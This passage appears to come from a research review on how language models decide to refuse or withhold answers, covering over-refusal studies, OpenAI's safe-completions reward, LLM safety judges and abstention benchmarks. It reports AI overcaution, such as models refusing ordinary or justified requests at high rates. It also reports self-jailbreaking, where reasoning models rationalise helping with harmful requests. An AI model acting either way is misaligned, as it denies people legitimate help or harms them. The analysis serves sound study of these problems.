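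If a model decides before it starts to reason, its answers should vary as much when the chain of thought is held fixed as when it isn't. If the reasoning determines the answer, fixing the chain should reduce the variation. For example, if one chain always leads to a refusal and another always leads to help, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across both chains but zero within each. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a clear drop in variation within fixed chains in all four models they tested. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment, the standard deviation within a fixed chain averaged 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was complete.

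To locate the decision more precisely, they took 32 requests where the chain of thought changed the outcome, cut the chain off after each sentence, let the model finish it ten times, and recorded when the outcomes stopped varying. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation shrank gradually during the reasoning. In a Llama model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, it often vanished after the first sentence.

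Opening sentences in the reasoning that meant nearly the same thing could lead the Llama model to refuse every time or to help almost every time. Another model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 responded to the same openings in broadly the same way. Kim and Kim found a similar shortcut in the reply, where a fixed opening encourages refusal.

So the text of the reasoning controls the decision in these models, but the reasons given in it may not. In the Llama model, a turn of phrase determined the decision before any deliberation took place. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may produce "reasoning that has the form of deliberation without its full function". GPT-OSS-20B seems closer to deliberating, which is encouraging for OpenAI's method. But it is also more than twice the size of the Llama model and had explicit safety training, while the Llama model had none on record, so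 we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

### Teaching a model to weigh the context

Reasoning can lead a model to help as easily as to refuse. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that after harmless training in maths or programming, reasoning models may assume that a user has good intentions and use that assumption to justify answering a harmful request. What a model learns to consider therefore matters at least as much as whether it reasons.

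Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the training data in *FalseReject* around the observation that many requests have both a safe and an unsafe reading, and that models tend to refuse them outright. They generated 16,000 requests that look harmful but are not, across 44 categories. One language model wrote a request intended to alarm, and a second judged whether it was unsafe. The researchers then tried the request on a pool of other models and kept it only if at least one refused and a final check found it harmless. People also checked that a safe answer was possible for each of the 1,100 test requests.

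Each training reply has four parts. It describes the safe and unsafe contexts in which someone might ask the question, answers fully for the safe ones, explains the concern with the unsafe ones and invites the user to clarify, and ends with a short summary and a caution. For reasoning models, the reply also comes with a chain of thought written by DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers fine-tuned models on about 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples of their own. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama 3 8B handled acceptably.

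| Training data | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (SORRY-Bench) | Harmless (OR-Bench) | Harmless (FalseReject) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, no reasoning | 100 | 94.7 | 44.6 | 57.4 |
| The same, plus FalseReject | 100 | 95.6 | 64.7 | 98.8 |
| General, with reasoning | 17.1 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 97.3 |
| The same, plus FalseReject | 100 | 97.8 | 100 | 100 |

The model in the third row, trained on general reasoning examples alone, refused almost nothing and handled only 17% of plainly harmful requests acceptably. Adding about one FalseReject example for every nine general ones corrected its handling of harmful requests without bringing back the false refusals.

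The scoring partly explains why the last row looks too good. Zhang and colleagues accept a "safe partial" answer, which engages with the request but omits anything harmful, for both harmful and harmless requests. A model that gave its four-part reply to everyone would therefore score 100% in every column without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. That might still be a good way to behave, and it is close to the idea behind safe-completions, which is to judge the answer instead of the asker. But the high scores are weak evidence that the model has learned to recognise context. In the second row, the gain is 41 points on FalseReject's own test and 20 on a test from another source, a familiar effect of the training distribution.

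Zhang and colleagues also ran their test on 29 existing models. Reasoning models had no consistent advantage. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 87.5% of the harmless requests, while o1 did worse than both the average non-reasoning model and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The test overstates how often models refuse harmless requests in everyday use, because the researchers chose requests that had already made some model refuse. Even so, o1's 6% refusal rate on XSTest was evidently a poor predictor of how it would treat harder requests of the same general kind.

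A later paper, *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, trains models to draft an answer inside the chain of thought and then judge whether the draft is safe to give. It reports better safety and fewer false refusals than competing methods.

### Recognising a bad rule and refusing anyway

If reasoning governs the decision, a model that finds a good reason to help should be more likely to help. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Blind Refusal* with requests for help breaking rules. They chose cases in which a rule did not deserve obedience because the authority behind it was illegitimate, its content was indefensible, someone applied it unfairly, or the person had a compelling reason for an exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates against families. They also included a control group of fair rules, which a model should not help anyone evade.

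A language model generated 1,290 such requests, written as informal pleas for help. Automated checks removed any request in which a moderate, impartial reader could defend the bad rule, or in which the method of evasion was a separate reason to refuse. Eighteen configurations of models current in April 2026 responded to every request, and GPT-5.4 classified the responses without being told which model had written them.

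The models refused 75.4% of the requests to get round bad rules, counting sympathetic replies that gave no help in doing so. In 56.5% of these refusals, the model's reply discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. *Evaluations of Model Judgment and Safety*, a newsletter from MINT Research, the lab behind the study, describes a case in which a school employee wanted to change a transgender student's name in an attendance log before the system emailed it to a violent parent. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined and offered to explain how database triggers work.

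The published percentages suggest that models were only slightly more likely to help when they discussed whether a rule was legitimate. Of the 19,430 replies about bad rules, 57.5% discussed the rule's legitimacy. Calculating from the refusals, I estimate that the models helped in about 26% of those replies and about 23% of the rest. Pooling eighteen configurations could hide a stronger link within some of them, and human reviewers thought the grader was too quick to count a reply as discussing legitimacy.

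GPT-5.4 also helped with requests about bad rules about as often when it reasoned first (9.7%) as when it did not (9.9%). More permissive models were not clearly better at telling bad rules from fair ones. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about bad rules, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade fair rules.

Pattison and colleagues interpret the refusals as failures of moral judgement. Some may be, but there are reasonable defences of the refusals. All the evidence that the rule is bad comes from the user's account, which the model can't check. A model might therefore decline because the story could be false, even if it classes the rule as unjust assuming the story is true. Many of the requests also called for risky knowledge. The researchers' own check flagged 57.4% of the requests as dual-use, meaning that the answer could also serve a harmful end.

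Neither defence covers all the refusals. The models still refused 59.6% of requests without the dual-use flag, and in many of those cases a false story would have done little damage.

The models did distinguish somewhat between bad and fair rules, helping with 24.6% of requests about bad rules and 4.2% of those about fair ones. The results fit Mowshowitz's worry about manuals. If a developer's policy treats helping people break rules as wrongdoing, a model that follows the policy will refuse no matter how well it understands the injustice. In that case, the model's reasoning governs its decision only on questions the policy leaves open.

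### Whether models can predict their own refusals

A model that decides whether to answer by consulting a rule it has learned should be able to predict whether it will refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to make this prediction about a request, then gave them the same request in a new conversation that did not include the prediction. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics, and each was worded three ways, giving 900 data points per model.

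Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted its own behaviour 95.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. Many of the requests were easy, though. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on the wording.

Raw accuracy mixes up how well a model can tell its future refusals from its future answers with how readily it predicts a refusal. Gondil separated the two with a measure from signal detection theory:

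d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model correctly predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of answers for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. The function z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the predictions are no better than chance. Overall, GPT-5.2 scored 2.40, equivalent to 88% hits and 12% false alarms. On requests that it usually but not always answered, it scored 0.51, equivalent to 60% hits and 40% false alarms.

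Llama had the lowest accuracy because it predicted refusals far too often. Its d′ was still high, at 3.29, so it ranked the requests well but set its threshold for predicting a refusal too low. Claude Sonnet 4 erred in the same direction, wrongly predicting a refusal 60 times and an answer only three times. Its predictions therefore implied a stricter standard than the one it applied.

High accuracy on clear cases is not strong evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone can guess that a model will refuse a blatantly harmful request. Gondil did not test whether one model could predict another's refusals equally well. Borderline cases are more informative, and the models predicted their own behaviour much less accurately on them. This is partly because their behaviour was inconsistent. GPT-5.2 treated different wordings of a request consistently only 75% of the time, compared with 87% to 89%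 for the Claude models.

Gondil suggests sending requests to a human reviewer when a model is unsure of its prediction. This could work for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because its highest-confidence predictions covered 85% of requests and were right 98.3% of the time. It would do little for GPT-5.2, which gave the highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

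## Safe-completions: judging the answer instead of the asker

Deliberative alignment taught OpenAI's models to reason about a written policy, but they still either answered or refused. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI adopted *safe-completions*, a training method that rewards a model for helping as much as it can without breaking the policy.

The company's reason was a weakness in o3, its previous leading reasoning model. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how o3 responded to one technical question worded two ways. It answered in full when the wording was neutral, but refused outright when the question sounded more like it came from someone with a plan. In its chain of thought, o3 treated the first version as a design calculation and the second as a request for weapons instructions.

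OpenAI's public announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, uses the example of a question about lighting fireworks. The person asking may be preparing a holiday display or building explosives. This is a harder problem than XSTest's question about killing a Python process, which has only one sensible reading, because a dual-use question doesn't contain enough information to tell who is asking.

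If a model can only answer fully or refuse, its developers have to choose one or the other for each kind of question. They can have it refuse all virology questions, which fails students and researchers, or answer them all and accept that some dangerous people will get detailed answers.

### Three kinds of reply and one reward

Safe-completion training keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment but changes what each one teaches. In the fine-tuning stage, the examples show the model choosing between three kinds of reply. It answers directly when a request is harmless. When the subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail. When it can't safely help even in part, it refuses, briefly explains why, and suggests a safe alternative.

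The larger change is in reinforcement learning. Two judge models read the request and the final answer, but not the chain of thought. One scores safety, s, from 0 for a severe or definite breach of the policy to 1 for full compliance. The other scores helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by helping in another way, such as explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is

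r = h × s

With invented scores, three replies to the same dual-use request might compare like this:

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer that breaks the policy | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

If the reward were h + s instead, the unsafe answer would earn 0.9, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. Multiplying h by s gives an unsafe answer no reward, however helpful it is.

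The reward also sets a threshold for answering in full. Suppose the judge gives a full answer either 0 or 1 for safety, and the model can't be sure which. If p is the probability that the answer passes, its average reward is 0.9p, which is higher than the partial answer's 0.6 only when p is above two-thirds. If the only alternative were a bare refusal, the full answer would have the higher average reward whenever p was above one-ninth. So rewarding partial answers should make a model more cautious about full ones, as well as more helpful when it withholds one.

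Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but the formula is less strict. A full answer with a minor breach, scored at s = 0.7, would get a reward of 0.63, slightly more than the partial answer that breaks no rules. A lot therefore depends on how harshly the judge scores borderline answers. And because s can't go below 0, a catastrophic answer is penalised no more than any other definite breach.

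### From apparent intent to meaningful facilitation

OpenAI also rewrote the policy that the safety judge applies. Under its earlier policy on wrongdoing, the model refused if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the decision depends on the answer, which must not provide *meaningful facilitation*, or help that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosing sensitive data and suggesting ideas can all lower that barrier. If a user asks how car thieves work, for example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods but nothing more specific.

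Under this standard, the tone of a question should matter less. A model can give the same overview whether the question is neutral or suggestive, because the overview is harmless either way.

The policy still considers intent, but only when a user openly says they want to do harm, such as blowing up a building. The model then refuses, even if the information is general enough to give to anyone else. Users can easily avoid this refusal by not mentioning their plans, but they then get only what OpenAI considers safe for everybody.

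### OpenAI's two comparisons

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 (no value, such as a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer).

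In one comparison, a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. The other comparison was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety on benign and malicious prompts stayed about the same, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, with safety 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

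The helpfulness score for malicious users can rise by a point or more without the model giving any harmful help. On this scale, a refusal that includes information about safety scores 2, and one that includes useful alternatives can score 3.

In both pairs, the safe-completion model's remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful, according to another grader that did not see OpenAI's policy. It rated how severe the harm could be and how likely it was. For example, on 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the same prompts, the two models in the controlled pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

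The graders look for much the same qualities that the judges rewarded in training, so some improvement was to be expected. Human reviewers provide a more independent check. Between three and five people compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, using their own judgement of what was safe. The results, in per cent, were:

| | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
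|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30 | 53 | 32 | 56 |

The rest of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to GPT-5 half as often as to o3, and in the controlled pair they gave it to the safe-completion model a third less often than to the other model. But the overall safety gain in that pair was only three points. The experiments are stronger evidence that the method makes models more helpful with no loss of safety than that it makes them much safer.

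The gains did not extend to every subject. OpenAI also used safe-completions in the faster version of GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits the method with making this version safer than GPT-4o on requests about illegal activity, which include most dual-use requests. The new version did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual content failures to be of low severity.

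### Whether wording still matters

The fireworks example suggests testing whether rewording a request makes the model's answer more or less safe. Yuan and colleagues did not run this test on a large scale, and they show GPT-5's reply only to the neutral wording.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues did test this in *OpenSafeIntent* (2026). They had GPT-5.4 write 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, a malicious and a dual-use version of a single task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the answers of 20 models.

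On average, models answered every wording of a dual-use prompt safely in 53% of the sets and every wording unsafely in 21%. In the other 25%, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. Some of this variation may be chance, because most of the models ran with random sampling and could have given a different answer to the same wording.

GPT-5.4's result is the most relevant because most of the 20 models did not have OpenAI's training. Uppaal and colleagues scored safe answers for helpfulness from 0 to 1 and gave unsafe answers 0, much like OpenAI's reward. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 0.63 compared with 0.48 across all models, but it was about as sensitive to wording as the others. The gap between its best and worst scores for the same prompt averaged 0.27, compared with 0.29 across all models. Among its safe answers alone the gap was 0.08, so most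 of the variation came from some answers being safe and others unsafe.

A general answer can also be unsafe, because an explanation without any steps can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. Across the models, the judge marked 58% of high-level answers to dual-use prompts as unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. It marked only 19% as unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that.

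These percentages show that leaving out the steps is often not enough to make an answer safe. Models may give high-level answers mainly to the riskiest requests, so the percentages don't show that making an answer more general makes it more dangerous.

### The model as judge of its own answer

The judges score answers only during training, so once the model is released, GPT-5 has to predict as it reasons whether the answer it is about to write would break the policy. This is still a classification problem, and the model can make both kinds of error.

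A model can also judge a request correctly and fail to act on that judgement. Uppaal and colleagues took dual-use prompts that a model had answered unsafely, then asked the same model whether each one called for a full answer, a restricted one or a refusal. GPT-5.4 often recognised that it should hold back. Wang and colleagues saw a similar failure in a model that delivered a draft it had just judged unsafe. But in the test by Uppaal and colleagues, offering "restricted" as an option was a strong hint. They also asked only about prompts the model had answered unsafely, so GPT-5.4 might choose caution for almost any sensitive request.

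A system can also produce replies that look like safe-completions by judging only the request. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) does this without retraining the model. Before the reply begins, the system compares the model's hidden state at the end of the request with a direction associated with refusing. If the two align, the system pushes the hidden states in that direction as the reply begins, then gradually shifts towards a second direction associated with explaining and offering alternatives. In tests on two small open models, this produced more constructive replies to harmful requests.

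OpenAI's method uses language models to judge answers, and their mistakes affect the training. If a judge fails to detect some type of harm, the model being trained can get the maximum score for producing it.

The reliability of such judges depends on what they are judging. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed closely with a human about which answers were unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are worse at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance than explicit harm such as violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy could fall to near chance on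 unfamiliar kinds of output.

Dual-use requests appear to be especially hard to judge. Uppaal and colleagues compared their judge with four people who rated harm from 0 to 3. On dual-use prompts, the judge was off by an average of 0.78, versus 0.56 for an individual person, and it usually rated the harm too low. None of this work tested OpenAI's own judges, but if they are similarly lenient, they will reward some answers that people would consider dangerous.

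A model's tendency to withhold can also change between versions. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without OpenAI's separate biology classifiers. This variant rarely refused the requests in one biology test, unlike earlier models tested in the same way (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, which is a good argument for adding classifiers that read the question and answer together.

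### What a harmless expert loses

If a model judges only the answer, it gives the same restricted reply to everyone, including people with a good reason to want the details. In OpenAI's fireworks example, GPT-5 declined to give any figures, referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. A professional who needed the calculation would have got a more useful answer from o3.

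OpenAI's main helpfulness score can't reflect this loss because it covers only safe answers. If the grader marks o3's full answer unsafe, that answer is left out of o3's average, while GPT-5's partial answer counts towards its own. The human comparison doesn't have this problem, and reviewers still found GPT-5 more helpful overall. But they were judging answers to other people's questions, and may not have noticed missing details that a specialist would want.

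Uppaal and colleagues provide some evidence that the average loss is small. When a model answered both the benign and dual-use versions of a task safely, its helpfulness score was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. But this comparison leaves out every task where the model failed to give a safe answer, and those may include the ones where an expert needs the most detail.

Most people seem to prefer a partial answer to a refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, assigned 480 people harmless or harmful motives for asking various questions, then had them rate the replies. Vague, general answers produced less than half as much negative reaction as flat refusals, and the assigned motive made almost no difference.

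But these answers were deliberately written to look cooperative, without mentioning that anything had been left out. Some people may have liked the answers because they thought they were complete. An expert who makes that mistake could be worse off than one who gets a refusal and looks elsewhere. GPT-5 avoided this problem in the fireworks example by stating what it would not provide.

### Bringing the asker back

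OpenAI has since made its models' behaviour depend more on who is asking. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure, and now applies it to the actions a model takes as well as the text it writes. But OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to withhold more, across a wider range of dual-use subjects, from users flagged as potentially high risk. Users known or predicted to be under 18 also get stricter limits on some subjects.

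The company also tests whether the model recognises an intention to commit violence or self-harm that becomes clear only over several messages. A model that evaluated each answer in isolation could miss that intention, because the same answer may be harmless to one person and dangerous to another.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. But the adjustments for flagged and younger users only make the model stricter. Giving a professional more detail than the default would require reliable evidence of who they are.

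## RefusalBench: withholding when the evidence is flawed

The filters described so far decide whether an answer would do harm. Models also have to withhold answers when they lack the knowledge or evidence to give one, as when a company's assistant is working from files that don't settle the question. Nobody is trying to trick the model here, so if its filter fails when the documents change, the cause is what the filter learned.

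Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals are related inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that both kinds shift the hidden states in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the directions were closest. But the two are not interchangeable. A probe trained on safety refusals correctly classified about 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only about 58% to 63% of the safety cases, where guessing would score 50%.

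### Six flaws and three intensities

Many products use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search system finds documents and the model answers from them. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, test whether models withhold when those documents can't support an answer. They start with sound questions that leading models answer correctly, then introduce one of six flaws:

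| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The text mentions a "bat", which could be the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | The document gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks who the chief executive is, and the document doesn't name one |
| False premise | The question asks about a company's "Mars division", which doesn't exist |
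| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, and the document gives two people's salaries |
| Opinion sought from facts | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the document gives only their dimensions |

RefusalBench uses 176 instructions for altering a question or document, about ten for each combination of flaw and intensity. At low intensity, a careful reader can resolve the flaw, so the model should still answer, and these cases measure false refusals. At medium and high intensity the model should withhold, so these cases measure *missed refusals*, where it answers anyway.

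Four language models carried out the instructions, and all four checked every result. On the single-document tests, they approved 91.0% of their own alterations on average but only 82.1% of each other's, so the researchers kept a test only if all four models approved it. This left 1,600 tests with one document and 1,506 with ten passages each. A human expert checked 180 tests from each set and passed 93.1% of the single-document tests and 88.3% of the ten-passage tests.

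### Why the tests are generated afresh

A fixed test loses value as models improve. Developers may tune their models to it, its items may leak into training data, and models may learn quirks of the test that have nothing to do with the skill. Muhamed and colleagues therefore recommend generating new items for each evaluation, and they give a mathematical argument for it. If a fixed test has n items, the chance that its score is ever wrong by more than ε is at most

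2 exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²)

Here Δ is how far the measured quantity has drifted since the test was written. With 1,600 items and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the limit on the risk is under 0.1% when there is no drift and 56% when the drift is 3 points. Once the drift reaches 5 points, the formula provides no guarantee. Δ is zero for a fresh test, so each new round adds less than 0.1% to the risk.

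But the formula assumes that the items are independent, and all 1,600 come from 100 original questions. If a model treated every version of a question alike, the test would in effect have 100 items, too few for any guarantee at this tolerance.

Fresh items also prevent only one of the two kinds of overfitting. They stop a model from memorising the test questions, but it can still learn the 176 patterns. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could get a high score by training on data from their generator, but reply that the model would still have to apply its skill to new questions and documents. That is true, but a shortcut can also carry over to new items, as it did for the star-and-moon network.

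### Detecting a flaw and naming it

Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models and variants, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, three Claude models up to Claude 4 Opus, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova models. These models are now old. Each model had to either answer or give a code for the flaw it found. *Refusal accuracy* is the share of flawed questions for which the model withheld an answer and gave the right code.

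Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy with one document, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% on the harder set, which has ten passages. DeepSeek-R1 did best on that set, at 47.4%. A refusal with the wrong code also counts as a failure, so the models may have refused some of the other flawed questions too.

With one document, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it named the right flaw in only 54.1% of its correct refusals. It also refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered. The smaller o4-mini wrongly refused 17.8% of answerable questions and missed 21.5% of necessary refusals. Models that wrongly refused less often tended to miss more refusals, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates.

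When models chose the wrong code, it was often the one for missing information. Their high scores for that flaw, between 76% and 98%, are therefore less impressive, since a model that used that code for everything would be right whenever it applied. No model scored above 31.1% on questions that asked for the wrong level of detail.

The format may also have encouraged refusals. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that offering "Unknown" as an option makes models withhold more often, and that a random word such as "Cerulean" has much the same effect. A list of six refusal codes could also increase refusals, so GPT-4o's 62.8% may overstate how often it would refuse similar questions in ordinary use.

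### Scale, reasoning and newer models

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor longer reasoning helps, but their evidence on scale is mixed. Refusal accuracy rose from 5.1% to 19.3% between the smallest and largest OLMo models and roughly tripled between the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, while the Qwen models stayed below 17% at every size. The gains did not track the models' ability to answer questions. The evidence on reasoning comes only from Claude 4 Sonnet, which gained less than one percentage point from up to 4,096 extra reasoning tokens.

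In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that scale had almost no effect on how well models withheld answers across 20 datasets. One question gives a dog's prescribed dose of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. Training for reasoning made models worse at withholding on questions like this, by 24% on average. The models often made up the missing detail, or gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their chain of thought.

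Newer models still often fail at this. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 889 questions for *HopRefusalBench*, each with two to five steps, one of which has no valid answer. They gave ten models a search tool and turned off their reasoning modes. The best, Qwen3.5, withheld for the right reason on 42.9% of the questions, compared with 26.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.2% for GPT-5.4. Search often did harm, overturning 20% to 67% of the correct refusals that models had made without it and correcting at most 17% of their failures.

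When these models did withhold, they gave the right reason 85% to 98% of the time, whereas models in RefusalBench often gave the wrong one. Xie and colleagues didn't tell the models that they could refuse, and let them explain in their own words. A model that withholds only after noticing a particular flaw can usually name it. The models in RefusalBench may have done worse partly because some refused on a vague suspicion and then had to pick a code for the reason. Since every question in the newer test is unanswerable, it can't show how often the same models would refuse sound questions.

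Models may also answer from a document that is fluent but wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three small models to withhold if their documents were insufficient. They answered no more than 3% of questions when the documents lacked the answer, but 41.6% when one passage had been edited to support a false answer. It is debatable whether this was a mistake, because the instructions also told the models to rely only on the documents, and by that standard the evidence was sufficient. Adding a second check, which withheld if the model's answer from memory disagreed with the documents, cut the 41.6% rate to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers.

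### Teaching a model to withhold

Models can be trained to withhold. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and c for saying that it doesn't know. If the model has probability p of being right, its average reward for answering is p. The reward therefore sets a threshold, as with safe-completions, and the model should answer only when p is greater than c.

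In practice, ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward can produce a model that never answers. Once a model withholds almost every time, it rarely produces a correct answer to learn from, and the training signal shrinks towards zero. Arora and colleagues avoid this by maximising

(1 − c) log P(correct) + c log(1 − P(wrong))

The first logarithm falls without limit as correct answers disappear, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems. On a set of competition maths problems, this training cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model could solve at most about a fifth of the problems, so it mostly learned to withhold answers.

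The training examples matter as much as the training objective. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang et al., AAAI-26) compares two ways of teaching models to withhold. *R-tuning* trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. *In-context fine-tuning* adds documents to the training questions. In one version, the documents are all irrelevant, and the model learns to answer only if it knows the answer without them. In another, the documents are useful, and the model learns to always answer.

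The table gives results, in per cent, for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. "Known" questions are those the model could usually answer without documents, and "right overall" counts both correct answers and proper refusals.

| Training | Ten irrelevant documents: known questions refused | Ten irrelevant documents: right overall | One useful document in ten: all questions refused | One useful document in ten: right overall |
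|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 29.0 | 0 | 86.3 |
| R-tuning | 67.8 | 45.7 | 7.0 | 83.0 |
| In-context, irrelevant documents | 27.0 | 62.0 | 23.0 | 78.7 |
| In-context, useful documents | 0 | 40.0 | 0 | 82.7 |

Even without extra training, irrelevant documents made the model refuse over a third of the questions it could have answered from memory. R-tuning nearly doubled these false refusals, while in-context training with irrelevant documents reduced them.

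But when one of the documents contained the answer, the model trained with irrelevant documents in its context refused 23% of the questions, while the untrained model refused none. It had seen no useful documents in this training and apparently learned to ignore the documents it was given. The model trained with useful documents made the opposite error. It had learned to treat documents as useful and never withheld an answer, even when all ten were irrelevant.

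### Confidence and answerability

A simpler filter needs no special training. It measures the model's confidence, usually from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, and withholds the answer if confidence is below a threshold. It doesn't distinguish between a wrong answer and an unanswerable question.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, shows that they are different problems. He tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and compared each model's confidence with a probe trained to detect answerability. The average scores for the smallest model, on a standardised scale, were:

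| | Confidence | Answerability probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model was right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model was wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from the rest but doesn't distinguish wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The probe identifies the unanswerable questions, though it gives right and wrong answers nearly the same score. Across the five models, probes ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for confidence.

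Hidden states also contain information about correctness, so the contrast is not a perfect reversal. In the three larger models, a separate probe trained to predict whether the answer would be right ranked right answers above wrong ones 80% to 88% of the time.

The near-perfect scores for answerability are also misleading. SelfAware's two kinds of question came from different sources, and a classifier that used only the question's words, without a language model, scored 87%. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a single Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false premise. The word-based classifier fell to 59% on CREPE, and the trained probes fell to between 69% and 73%. Confidence was close to useless, at 50% to 58%. The probes detect something beyond wording, but much less than the first test suggested.

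Even a mediocre probe can be useful. When Wagner told a Llama model to point out false premises, it objected to 74% of the questions that had one and 57% of those that didn't. When he gave the instruction only for questions the probe flagged, the rates were 42% and 14%. The instruction alone had mostly made the model more willing to object to any question, and adding the probe made its objections more selective.

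Wagner also proposes answering only if confidence and answerability each pass a separate threshold. With both kinds of error held within set limits, this rule kept 12 of the Llama model's 16 correct answers, while a confidence threshold alone kept five. Sixteen answers are too few to estimate how large the advantage is.

### Overfitting without an adversary

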